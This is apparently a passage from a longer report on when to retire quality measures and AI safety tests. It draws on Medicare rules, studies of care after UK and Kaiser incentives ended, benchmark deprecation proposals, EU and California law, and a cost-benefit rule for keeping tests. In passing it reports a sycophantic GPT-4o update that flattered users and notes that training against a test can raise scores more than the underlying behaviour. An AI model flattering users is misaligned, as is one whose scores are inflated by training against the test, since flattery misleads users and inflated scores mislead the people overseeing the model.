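Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, calls a measure topped out when nearly all hospitals do so well that it no longer shows meaningful differences or improvement. Its rule for outpatient departments is in eCFR's *Requirements under the Hospital Outpatient Quality Reporting (OQR) Program*, part of the online code of federal regulations. A topped-out measure meets two conditions:

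- The gap between the 75th and 90th percentiles of hospitals' scores is within twice the standard error of the full data set.
- The truncated coefficient of variation is 0.10 or less. This is the standard deviation divided by the mean, after leaving out the most extreme scores (usually 5% at each end).

Suppose 400 hospitals report how many of their surgery patients received an antibiotic on time. The 75th percentile is 99.5%, the 90th is 99.8%, and the standard deviation is 4 points. The standard error is 4/√400, or 0.2 points, so the 0.3-point gap between the percentiles is within the limit of two standard errors, or 0.4 points. After trimming, the mean is 97% and the standard deviation is 2.9 points, which gives a coefficient of variation of 0.03, so the measure is topped out. If 3,600 hospitals had the same spread of scores, the limit would be 0.13 points and the measure would not be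 topped out. The saturation index for AI benchmarks is sensitive to size in the same way.

Neither condition reveals much about the worst hospitals. The first compares good hospitals with very good ones, and the second leaves out the bottom 5%. In the example, the measure would still be topped out even if the 20 worst hospitals averaged 84%. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the rule to safety tests, which are meant to find the one bad model.

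The rule also needs care when a lower figure is better. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, compared the 25th and 10th percentiles of such measures for dialysis clinics in its *Topped-out Analysis of Clinical Measures Proposed for the PY 2021 ESRD QIP* (2017). The coefficient of variation can also change greatly depending on whether a measure counts failures or successes. If surgery centres burn 0.1% of patients on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the coefficient is 1.0. It falls to about 0.001 if the same results are scored as the share of patients without burns. A refusal test would have the same problem, because its coefficient would depend on whether the developer reported failures or safe answers.

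CMS weighs eight factors before removing an outpatient measure, including whether it is topped out. Three others concern whether the measure still promotes good care: higher scores may not improve patients' outcomes, clinical guidelines may have changed, or reporting may have harmful side effects. Another three apply when an available alternative is better because it covers more settings or patients, is closer in time to the outcomes that matter, or predicts them better. The last is whether the measure's costs outweigh its benefits. The list for hospital payments, in eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts* (2012), is similar but includes measures that are not feasible to carry out.

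CMS keeps measures by default and decides on removal case by case. Under its outpatient rule, CMS will not remove a measure "solely on the basis of meeting any specific factor", but the rule doesn't list grounds for keeping a topped-out measure. One sensible ground is that the measure tracks a rare but serious harm. Leapfrog Group still uses Medicare data to report burns at surgery centres because a burn is rare and a sign of poor care, according to its *Percentage of Patients Who Experience a Burn Prior to Discharge*. CMS also resumed collecting surgery centres' data on patient falls in 2023, according to its *Ambulatory Surgical Center Quality Reporting (ASCQR) Program*.

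Medicare has removed measures in bulk. Quality Reporting Center's *IQR Program Rule History* lists 19 that the hospital programme dropped in its 2015 rule, which also set out the criteria for deciding when a measure is topped out.

### Where performance fell

Most of the evidence on what happens after a health service drops a quality measure comes from the UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework, which has paid general practices for meeting quality measures since 2004. These payments originally made up 20–25% of practices' income, according to *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025).

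The scheme dropped many measures in 2014. In *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018) tracked 12 of these and six that stayed, using records from 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. They compared performance after the change with the trend before it. In the first year, performance fell on all 12 dropped measures and changed little on the six that stayed. Recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points, thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid by 12.1, and cholesterol control in heart disease by 10.7.

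The 12 measures were not chosen at random, so they may have differed from the six in other ways. Scotland offers a better comparison because it abolished the whole scheme in 2016, while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two countries on 16 measures. Scotland had fallen significantly behind on 12 of them after one year and on 10 after three.

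| Type of measure | Change in Scotland relative to England after three years, in points |
|---|---|
| Care plans for serious mental illness | −40.2 |
| Foot checks in diabetes | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure control (six measures) | −10.4 to −18.5 |
| Blood sugar control in diabetes (three measures) | −2.1 to −5.0 |
| Flu vaccination (four measures) | −2.4 to −3.9, none significant |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | −1.4, not significant |

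The Kaiser Permanente study is older and had a weaker design. Kaiser, a large health provider in California, paid its facilities for meeting targets. It stopped paying for two kinds of screening because rates were fairly high and no longer seemed to be improving. *The impact of removing financial incentives from clinical quality indicators* (Lester, Schmittdiel and colleagues, 2010) tracked the results at 35 facilities. Eye screening for people with diabetes rose from 84.9% to 88.1% over five years with the incentive, then fell to 80.5% over the next four years. Cervical screening fell from 78.0% to 74.3% over five years without the incentive.

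Those figures work out to average declines of 1.9 and 0.7 points a year. The study's regressions give 3.1 and 1.6, probably because they measure the difference from years when Kaiser was paying.

Kaiser removed each incentive from all its facilities at the same time, so Lester and colleagues had no facilities to compare against. But cervical screening began to rise again when Kaiser restored the incentive in 2006, which makes it less likely that the earlier fall was a coincidence. Matias, Jacobs and Aragón found a similar pattern in the UK in *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (2024). Weight checks for people with serious mental illness changed immediately when the payment ended and again when it returned.

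### Where performance held

An earlier UK study, *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014), came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It examined eight measures at 644 practices. The scheme had dropped six of the measures in 2011 because scores had reached a ceiling. A year later, five of the six did not differ significantly from the expected level, and the sixth, cholesterol checks in heart disease, was 1.2 points below it.

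However, practices still had a reason to do the work after the scheme dropped these measures. It stopped paying them to measure a diabetic patient's blood pressure, for example, but still paid them to keep it under control, and it counted a patient without a reading as a failure. A practice could not do well on the remaining measure without doing what the dropped one required, so the dropped one was redundant. The study is good evidence that removing a redundant measure is safe, but it provides little evidence about removing the only measure of something.

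Flu vaccination for people with asthma is a stronger example. The scheme dropped this measure in 2006 after new evidence cast doubt on the benefit, and about two-thirds of the patients were not covered by any other vaccination payment. Even so, the vaccination rate stayed between 78% and 79%, and the adjusted fall over six years was only 0.7 percentage points. Vaccination also held up fairly well in Scotland. Perhaps a yearly campaign that staff and patients expect is easier to sustain than a form that someone has to remember to fill in.

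In a study of Medicare's star ratings for private insurance plans, *Does Removing Financial Incentives Lead to Declines in Performance?*, Reid, Kommareddi and colleagues (2021) found no decline in performance after incentives were removed, according to Morales and colleagues, who note that the incentives were part of a broader improvement programme. In April 2026, CMS decided to remove 11 measures from these ratings, some of them because most plans scored alike (Healthcare Brew, *What does a star system makeover mean for Medicare Advantage?*, 2026).

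Ho and colleagues combined results for 31 withdrawn UK measures. The median fall relative to the earlier trend was 10.7 points after one year and 12.8 after three. Most of the 31 come from the studies of England in 2014 and Scotland in 2016, so the review does not independently confirm their findings. The median also excludes the main contrary evidence, the study by Kontopantelis and colleagues, which the review discusses separately.

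Their most useful finding for a retirement decision is that a measure's score before removal did not predict how far it fell afterwards (correlation 0.16). With 31 measures, only a correlation above about 0.36 would have been statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, it provides no evidence that measures with high scores are safer to remove.

### Payment, attention and record-keeping

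Much of the recorded decline probably came from changes in record-keeping rather than in care. A doctor may still discuss diet with a patient but stop ticking the box that says so. A doctor can also write a blood pressure reading in free text, where the measure doesn't count it, so control appears to worsen although nobody's blood pressure has risen. Prescriptions and laboratory results enter the record almost automatically, and Scotland's smallest declines were on measures that depend on them or on vaccinations. Morales and colleagues concluded that the effect on actual care was probably negative but small.

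The 12-point fall in thyroid testing in England is the best evidence that some care was actually lost, because laboratory tests are recorded whether or not anyone is paying for them. The fall in cholesterol control is less clear evidence, since fewer tests would lower that score even if patients' cholesterol stayed the same.

In nearly all of these studies, payment and attention also ended together. When Kaiser's central office removed the incentive for eye screening, it stopped sending reminder lists too. After removing the incentive for cervical screening, it kept sending reminders and reporting each facility's results, and screening declined more slowly. That fits the idea that attention matters, but two kinds of screening are not enough to show it.

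*The impact of removing financial incentives and/or audit and feedback* (Hocking, Wood and colleagues, 2022) measured the effects of removing payments and feedback separately in a randomised trial. Australian clinics had been receiving AU$5–8 for each chlamydia test of a young patient, along with quarterly reports on their doctors' testing rates, which a researcher delivered in person. The team randomly assigned 59 clinics to lose the payments, the reports, both or neither, and got usable data from 55. Testing fell by 2.6 percentage points more in clinics that lost the reports than in those that kept them (95% interval 0.2 to 5.4). The corresponding difference for payments was 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

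The authors conclude that feedback sustains testing better than payment does. That seems a little strong, because the interval for payments runs from a 3.5-point fall to a 1.7-point rise and overlaps heavily with the interval for feedback. The payments were also small, at about AU$820 per clinic per year. Only about 20% of patients were being tested at the start, so the trial can't show what happens when testing is already near its maximum. It does show that a measure can matter even when little money is attached to it. Keeping a measure doesn't guarantee that testing will be sustained, though, since testing fell even in the clinics that kept both feedback and payments.

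In Tower Hamlets, in east London, practices could leave the national scheme for a local one without losing money, and 29 of 36 did. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) found a small but statistically significant fall in the scores of the practices that left. Because practices chose whether to leave, those that did may already have been different from those that stayed.

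### What carries over to AI tests

The narrow lesson for AI developers is that a high score may depend on continued use of the test. Retiring a test doesn't change a finished model, but it might change the next one, because staff choose training data and snapshots partly by looking at test scores. If a refusal score stays at 99% because somebody fixes every drop before release, the score doesn't show that the test is unnecessary. Such scores can fall even while the developer tracks them, as GPT-5.1 Thinking's did on self-harm.

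The size of the declines does not show how far scores would fall after an AI test is retired, because models have no income to protect and no AI test is quite like a box that a doctor ticks after a conversation. The recording problem does have a loose parallel in AI, since training against a test can raise the score more than it improves the underlying behaviour. If the score later drops, the developer would need other evidence to know how much the behaviour had changed.

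The lesson applies mostly to refusal and alignment tests, where developers train models to score well. Developers don't usually train models to fail a hacking test, so retiring one removes much less pressure. Retiring an easy refusal test is also less risky if a harder one remains and any model that passes the harder one would also pass the easy one. Blood pressure checks met that condition, but two refusal tests on the same topic may not.

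After retiring a test, a developer has to run it again to find out whether the score depended on its being in the suite. Lester and colleagues suggest continuing to monitor a dropped measure and deciding beforehand how large a decline would trigger a review. In the UK, the central database stopped tracking dropped measures, so Kontopantelis and colleagues had to rebuild them from patients' records. They tried to rebuild 11 and gave up on three, including a lung-function test. Practices had officially reported that test for more than 90% of eligible patients, but the rebuilt rate was close to zero because the database of patients' records had not captured the relevant codes.

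## Published rules for withdrawing a test

Researchers could study the UK's dropped health measures because patients' records remained. A private AI test leaves no comparable record unless the developer keeps a working copy and announces that the test is no longer in use. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a procedure for withdrawing benchmarks openly. In the paper, "deprecating" a benchmark means that people should stop using it to evaluate current and future models. This goes further than retiring a test, which only removes it from one developer's routine.

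### Seven criteria without thresholds

The framework lists seven reasons for withdrawal. It also distinguishes full deprecation from partial deprecation, in which the owner fixes or removes the faulty parts and keeps the rest.

| Criterion | What has gone wrong | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are close to the ceiling | None given |
| Contamination | Models have memorised the data | Often partial |
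| Statistical bias | A model can score well by exploiting unbalanced answers | Often partial |
| Annotation errors | Too many of the reference answers are wrong | Depends on how many |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters, or models have effectively solved it | Usually full |
| Invalidated assumptions | The test relies on a simplification that no longer holds | Usually full |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | None given |

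Annotation errors show why partial deprecation is useful. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a review of MMLU, a general knowledge test, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed but in only 6.49% of questions overall. Removing the virology section would fix much of the problem in that subject and keep the others. Their example of an invalidated assumption is a test in which the model must find one fact hidden in a very long text. Real systems often have to find several facts and reason about them together, so correcting individual questions would not fix the test.

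The paper sets no numerical thresholds, which it treats as beyond its scope. It compares the criteria to case law, in which precedent and experience gradually settle what counts. Leaving out a cutoff was probably wise, because the saturation index for a single test changes so much with its settings. But this approach relies on real precedents, and the paper's two sample reports are partly fictional, so a developer with a borderline test has little guidance.

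The criteria also cover benchmarks in general and fit safety tests only loosely. They don't include redundancy or a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The saturation criterion is the same for refusal tests and capability tests, and the framework doesn't specify what evidence will replace a capability test that models have mastered.

### Assessment, reporting and notification

The procedure has three phases. In the assessment phase, the benchmark's owner regularly checks it against the criteria, reads published criticism and asks users for their views. The owner then writes a report that gives the reasons and evidence, a timetable, any replacement, and advice on how to interpret past results. The report should say who may still use the benchmark, for example for research. In the notification phase, the owner announces the decision wherever it first published the benchmark,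 marks the old version clearly, and contacts users whose evaluations may no longer be valid.

One of the sample reports withdraws part of the original SWE-bench with six months' notice and recommends SWE-bench Verified instead. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified less than a year after the paper appeared, so a recommended replacement should come with a review date.

Much of this comes from *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021), which examined six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or cut back after outside criticism. In 2019, Microsoft deleted one of them, a collection of face photographs called MS-Celeb-1M, without explaining why on the dataset's website. Less than two months later, somebody uploaded a copy to a file-sharing site, and researchers went on to use the data hundreds of times in published papers. Only the creators of Tiny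 Images, another of the six, publicly asked people to delete their copies.

Luccioni and colleagues proposed a standard report, a permanent identifier for each dataset and a central directory of withdrawals. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) similarly suggests that sites that host datasets keep a page for each one withdrawn, with the report and the original description. San Joaquin and colleagues added the criteria for benchmarks, the option of partial deprecation and a larger role for outside bodies.

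These proposals mainly address public data that people keep using after its owner has withdrawn it. The usual problem with a developer's private tests, such as OpenAI's Standard refusal set, is that outsiders can't tell whether the developer still runs them. For these tests, the report matters much more than the directory.

### Withdrawal by outsiders

Some benchmarks have no active owner, and some owners refuse to act. San Joaquin and colleagues would therefore let government agencies, industry consortia and public-interest groups publish lists of deprecated benchmarks. These groups would have to give reasons for each entry and hear appeals. The appeals process would need at least a contact person, a deadline and the option of partial deprecation. The paper also recommends a review board of independent experts.

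In one of their scenarios, a safety institute urgently lists a university group's benchmark on making controlled chemicals. The group appeals, and the institute tells it what to fix. Once the group produces a better version, the institute changes the benchmark's entry to direct readers to the new version. The authors suggest that the European Commission's AI Office could keep a similar list for tests of dangerous capabilities, and that developers selling models in the EU would have to update their model documentation after each notice.

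An outside body can judge only the tests it can see. It could list BBQ, which is public, but it could say little about Anthropic's harmful prompts or OpenAI's conversations without access to them.

The paper also recommends that compliance rules discourage the use of deprecated benchmarks, and suggests that blocking access to models tested on them would speed up the benchmarks' retirement. A regulator that applied this strictly could do harm, because penalising developers for occasionally running an archived test would discourage archiving. A better rule would penalise developers for presenting a score from a deprecated test as their main evidence of safety.

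### Why developers keep flattering tests

San Joaquin and colleagues argue that AI companies have little incentive to withdraw benchmarks that make their models look superior. Changing benchmarks breaks the continuity of leaderboards, casts doubt on earlier claims and complicates public messaging. A benchmark's creators may also want to protect their work and reputation. No regulator requires a review, so old benchmarks stay in use.

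This explanation fits refusal tests better than capability tests. A refusal score of 99% looks good in a system card, but solving every Cybench challenge shows only that a model is good at hacking. A developer concerned with appearances would keep its old refusal tests and drop its old capability tests, which is roughly the pattern in Anthropic's cards. This pattern doesn't establish the motive, since a mastered capability test also loses its value as evidence of safety. OpenAI also stopped publishing its Standard scores even though they were near-perfect.

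### Version numbers and archives

Test libraries have detailed rules for changing a test. Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 200 tasks for Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute. Under the collection's *Task Versioning* rules, every task has a version such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect scores, such as a new prompt, a corrected grader or different questions. The letter changes when users have to run the task differently. Each new version needs an entry in the task's changelog. The *Versioning and Changelog Policy* sets similar rules for releases of the whole library.

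System cards would benefit from the same convention. OpenAI gives a general warning not to compare Production Benchmarks scores across cards, but a version number next to each score would show which comparisons are unsafe. Even small repairs can change results. In June, Anthropic made very minor revisions to its biology scores for Claude Opus 4.8 after discovering that some tool calls had failed.

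The Inspect Evals rules cover how to change a task but not when to withdraw one. They make archiving fairly easy, because anyone can install an older release and run the old version. However, this preserves only what the release contains. Version 3-A of MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, omits a contest on recognising whales because it had become unavailable. A developer that archives a test therefore needs its own copy of the data, as well as the grader, which may be a language model that another company can switch off.

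MLCommons, an industry consortium, ties test replacement to a schedule. It publishes results from MLPerf, its speed tests for AI hardware, in numbered rounds and updates the set of tests between rounds. In the first training round of 2025, for example, a test based on Llama 3.1 405B replaced one based on GPT-3. MLPerf does not test safety, but its schedule gives people a regular occasion to ask which tests to retire. Safety teams in other industries seldom have one.

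### Overlap runs

In an overlap run, a developer tests the same models on the old and new versions of a test, so that readers can separate a change in the models from a change in the test. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example with illustrative numbers. GPT-4o scores 0.909 on version 3 of MLE-Bench, and GPT-5 scores 0.955 on version 4, which allows more time per task. GPT-4o scores 0.920 on version 4, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from the new version.

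A developer can compare an old model fairly with a new one by running the old model on the new version of a test or the new model on the old version. Connecting a long series of old scores to a new series requires running several models on both versions. METR did part of this in January 2026, when it expanded the suite it uses to estimate the length of tasks that models can complete. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and METR re-estimated earlier models on the larger suite.

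Anthropic's overlap run for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about laboratory problems and includes images, covered two models:

| Model | Old version | Updated version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 | +0.03 |

Anthropic wrote that the updated test "maintains parity" with the old one and that the deviations did not reflect meaningful differences in the capabilities it was assessing. Whether that is right depends on what the scores are used for.

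The test is clearly outdated as a check against Anthropic's threshold for notable capability. A model reaches that threshold by matching human experts, who averaged 0.221. Both models score about two and a half times that on either version.

Arguably, neither version shows which model has more virology knowledge. VCT has 322 questions, according to SecureBio, which co-developed the test. At scores near 0.57, the choice of questions gives each score a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the two models' errors were independent, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of 3.9 points, so gaps of 3 and 4 points could easily be due to chance. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, but Anthropic published only the totals.

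In July, however, when Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version against 0.56 for Mythos 5, Anthropic called the result "an improvement". If a 3-point difference is too small to mean anything in September, the July result did not show an improvement.

The claim of parity is weaker. If both versions use the same questions, the random error in comparing a model's two scores comes mostly from variation between runs, not from the choice of questions. SecureBio measured a version of GPT-5.5 at 52.0% ± 0.3% over at least ten runs. If the 0.3 is a standard error, a single run varies by about 1 point. Opus 5 went from 3 points ahead of Mythos 5 to 4 points behind. Even if each of the four scores came from a single run, that 7-point swing would be 3.7 standard errors. Claude models may vary more than GPT-5.5, but on these figures something other than chance probably changed the scores.

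One possible explanation is that Anthropic decided in July to report Opus 5's highest score among several snapshots. If five snapshots were equally good and their scores had 1 point of noise, the highest score would be about 1 point above the average. That explains some of Opus 5's fall, but not Mythos 5's rise.

The questions may also have changed. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes VCT-V2, a set of 279 questions released on July 24, 2026. Anthropic says only that its update supports newer models' thinking and effort settings, so it may not have used that set. If it did, and VCT-V2 is just the original set with 43 questions removed, Opus 5 must have answered about 85% of the removed questions correctly and Mythos 5 about 37%. Two models with such similar totals are unlikely to differ that much on those questions. The new settings seem a more likely cause, since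 they could easily help one model and hurt another.

Two models are too few to establish parity. The average change was half a point, but the individual changes were large and in opposite directions. If changes of that size are typical, Anthropic would need about 24 models to estimate the average change to within 2 points. A smaller run would still be useful if it used the same model snapshots and settings on both versions, repeated each test several times and compared the answers question by question.

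### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to run rigorous evaluations for each systemic risk. They also agree to send the AI Office a report on each model, describing the tests, the scoring method and the results.

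California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments under the framework and the results. Anthropic describes how it meets both sets of obligations in its Frontier Compliance Framework.

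Both texts regulate changes to the framework, but neither requires a developer to give notice when it drops a test. In the EU, a company that updates its framework has to add a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. In California, a developer that makes a "material modification" has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the Act does not define "material".

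Whether the public learns about a dropped test can depend on how detailed the developer's framework is. If Anthropic's framework included CoBench and its 85% threshold, removing them would probably count as a material modification. If it committed Anthropic only to assessing whether models can automate research, Anthropic could replace CoBench without a separate explanation. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

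The legal duties also leave out much of a typical test suite. California's Act covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so it would rarely apply to a test of bias or of answers about self-harm. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader, but companies send their model reports to the AI Office, and the Code requires them to publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risks.

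The EU's standard puts some pressure on developers to replace outdated tests, because a hacking test that every new model passes is hardly state of the art. In California, a developer that stopped running a test but implied that it still ran it could break the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic went further than either text appears to require when it announced in its September card that it planned to drop the DNA synthesis screening test.

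### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, tracked hacking, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. The persuasion category covered the risk that a model could convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 as "Medium" in this category, one level below the rating that would have prevented release.

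In February 2025, OpenAI kept the model behind its deep research tool out of its API while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion. On April 15, it published a new framework without a persuasion category. The system card for o3 and o4-mini, released the next day, covered the three categories the company now tracked.

OpenAI explained the change through new criteria. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

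Critics immediately objected to the change. Fortune quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who considered it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said the change ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or people living under authoritarian governments.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for using other methods. Its persuasion tests had models argue with simulated or historical opponents, for instance by replying to posts from a Reddit debating forum. Real influence operations also need accounts, audiences and money, so investigating them probably reveals more about actual harm than a debating score does. The old tests would probably not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI released ten days later, because they did not measure how readily a model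 flattered users.

But investigations detect misuse only after it has started, and only on services that OpenAI controls. The company can't monitor what people do with its downloadable gpt-oss models, so a test before release is one of the few ways to learn how persuasive such models are.

OpenAI explained its decision well but handled the transition poorly, judged by the framework San Joaquin and colleagues published a few months later. It published its criteria, so outsiders could dispute them. But it gave no notice period, named no replacement test and offered no way to appeal.

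Three months after OpenAI removed the category, the EU's Code of Practice listed harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The other three are weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. OpenAI signed the Code and so agreed to assess much of what it had just stopped tracking.

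## Weighing one test

OpenAI's criteria for dropping persuasion applied to a whole category of risk. Whether to retire a single test depends on what the developer would do with the result. If it would release the model with the same safeguards whatever the score, the test can't improve the release decision. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much learning something is expected to improve a decision.

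*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) separates the value of perfect information, meaning certain knowledge of the truth, from the value of one imperfect observation. If even perfect information would cost more than it is worth, the search should stop. This gives a quick first check for any safety test. If knowing for certain whether the new model has the fault the test is meant to detect wouldn't change the developer's plans, the developer doesn't need to estimate the test's accuracy. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying which decisions depend on an evaluation before building it, and the same question applies when a test gets old.

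### How Anthropic decides on its costliest trials

Anthropic already reasons this way about uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic says it may omit these trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

Retiring a laboratory trial of novices using language models would save a lot of time and work. In the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), paid novices completed safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, then attended an average of 37 out of 39 laboratory sessions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) warns that ethics review, experiments and interpretation could take weeks to months. If a developer has already run such a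 trial on a stronger model and chosen safeguards to match, repeating it on a weaker one will rarely change anything.

For Mythos 5.1, which did advance the frontier of capability, Anthropic ran expensive exercises. In one, five PhD biologists worked with language-model experts for 16 hours on a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists'. Anthropic still had to decide whether the model could replace rare experts, so this result could have affected its conclusion.

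The weak point is that someone has to judge, mostly from cheaper tests, whether a model advances the frontier. A model can be weaker than its predecessor overall but stronger at one dangerous task. If the cheaper tests miss that strength, nobody will order the trial that would have found it.

### A rule for one test

A developer can make the comparison explicit. A test is worth running on the next release if

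p × u × L > C + f × A

where

- p is the chance that the next model has the fault
- u is the chance, if it does, that only this test catches the fault and the developer acts on it
- L is the loss avoided by catching the fault before release
- C is the cost of running the test
- f is the chance of a false alarm
- A is the cost of investigating one.

The rule resembles Microsoft's formula for skipping software tests, except that L includes harm to users. L covers only the harm that catching a fault early would prevent. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, which limited the damage, but a fault that users can't see might last for months.

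The numbers below are invented.

| | Only good test for the fault | Another test catches nearly the same faults |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| u | 20% | 1% |
| L | $10 million | $10 million |
| Benefit, p × u × L | $10,000 | $500 |
| Running cost, C | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| False alarms, f × A | 5% × $20,000 = $1,000 | 5% × $20,000 = $1,000 |
| Decision | Keep | Drop |

The break-even value of p is 0.15% in the first case and 3% in the second.

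The quantity u is the product of three probabilities. The 500-prompt refusal test in the earlier example catches a fivefold rise in failures about 56% of the time. If the rest of the suite would miss that rise 40% of the time, and the developer acts on 90% of real alarms, u is 0.56 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 20%. If the rest of the suite would miss it only 2% of the time, u falls to about 1%.

The chance that a developer will act on a test result is easy to overestimate. In August 2026, OpenAI's test with simulated users showed that unacceptable replies about self-harm had tripled in an update, but the company released it anyway. The result may have influenced later monitoring or training.

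For a capability test, the "fault" is that the model has crossed a danger threshold. Once both harmless and dangerous models master the test, u is zero. It is also zero if the developer will apply the strict safeguards regardless of the score, as Anthropic does for known biological weapons.

### What tests cost to run

System cards rarely give the cost of running a test, so most published figures are for public benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collects the costs of running AI agents on seven of these benchmarks, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) adds figures for some that are more expensive.

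| Test | Median cost of one run | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service, 50 tasks) | $22 | $180 |
| GAIA (general assistance, 165 tasks) | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 of its tasks) | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing, 300 tasks) | $276 | $1,610 |
| PaperBench (replicating 20 research papers) | About $9,500 | Not given |

The PaperBench figure is an estimate for one evaluation, not a median. The safety test *PiSAs* (2026), which checks whether agents serving several users keep private information private, cost about $0.24 per scenario.

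Refusal tests cost even less. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the list price of Claude Opus 4.7 as $5 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $25 per million written. If each prompt has 100 tokens, each answer has 500, and a grader at the same price reads both and writes 200 more, a test with 500 prompts costs about $10 and one with 20,000 costs about $420.

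Repeating runs multiplies these costs. Hugging Face estimates that running each combination eight times in one large comparison of agents would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Although prices have fallen, *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified has stayed roughly constant, and that for some models it is now thousands of dollars. A speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

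When a refusal test is cheap to run, nearly all its cost comes from false alarms. If C in the second invented case were $10 instead of $2,000, the test would still cost $1,010 per release for a benefit of $500. But if a reviewer could settle each alarm for $200 by reading the flagged answers, the cost would fall to $20 and the test would be well worth keeping. Before dropping a test that is cheap to run, a developer should probably ask why its alarms take so long to investigate.

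### Where the rule is weak

Both p and u are guesses, and a developer's own record does little to improve the guess for p. After 12 releases without a certain fault, its true rate could still be as high as 22% per release, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below the break-even value of 0.15% would take about 2,000 fault-free releases. Pooling results across tests helps a little. If a suite of 100 tests has revealed six real regressions over 12 releases, the average is 0.5% per test per release, which is a reasonable starting point for a test with no record of its own.

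The benefit is still very uncertain. If p might be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%, and u from 2% to 50%, the benefit in the example ranges from $100 to $250,000. The cautious approach is to drop a test only if its benefit is below its cost even with the high estimates of p and u. For many tests, this comparison won't give a clear answer, and those tests are candidates for an option between keeping and deleting.

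The rule also assumes that dropping the test leaves p unchanged. Some of the health measures fell after the incentives ended, and training staff might similarly pay less attention to a problem that no longer shows up in their results. In the second case, if dropping the test raised p from 0.5% to 2%, keeping it would be worth about $3,500, slightly more than its cost.

Almost any cheap test of a catastrophic risk justifies its cost, including the near-duplicate in the example, because L is so large. If L is $1 billion, one of the damage thresholds in California's law, a $3,000 test pays for itself when p × u is only three in a million. But a developer can't investigate every alarm from a thousand such tests, even if each one is justified on its own.

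When reviewers' time is the limit, it makes more sense to compare tests with one another. L is the same for tests of the same catastrophe, so it drops out. Suppose one test has a p × u of 0.1% and takes 40 hours of reviewers' time per release, and another has a p × u of 0.05% and takes five. The five-hour test provides four times as much protection per hour, so it should come first. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to put a price on a catastrophe, at least until it has to decide how many reviewers to hire.

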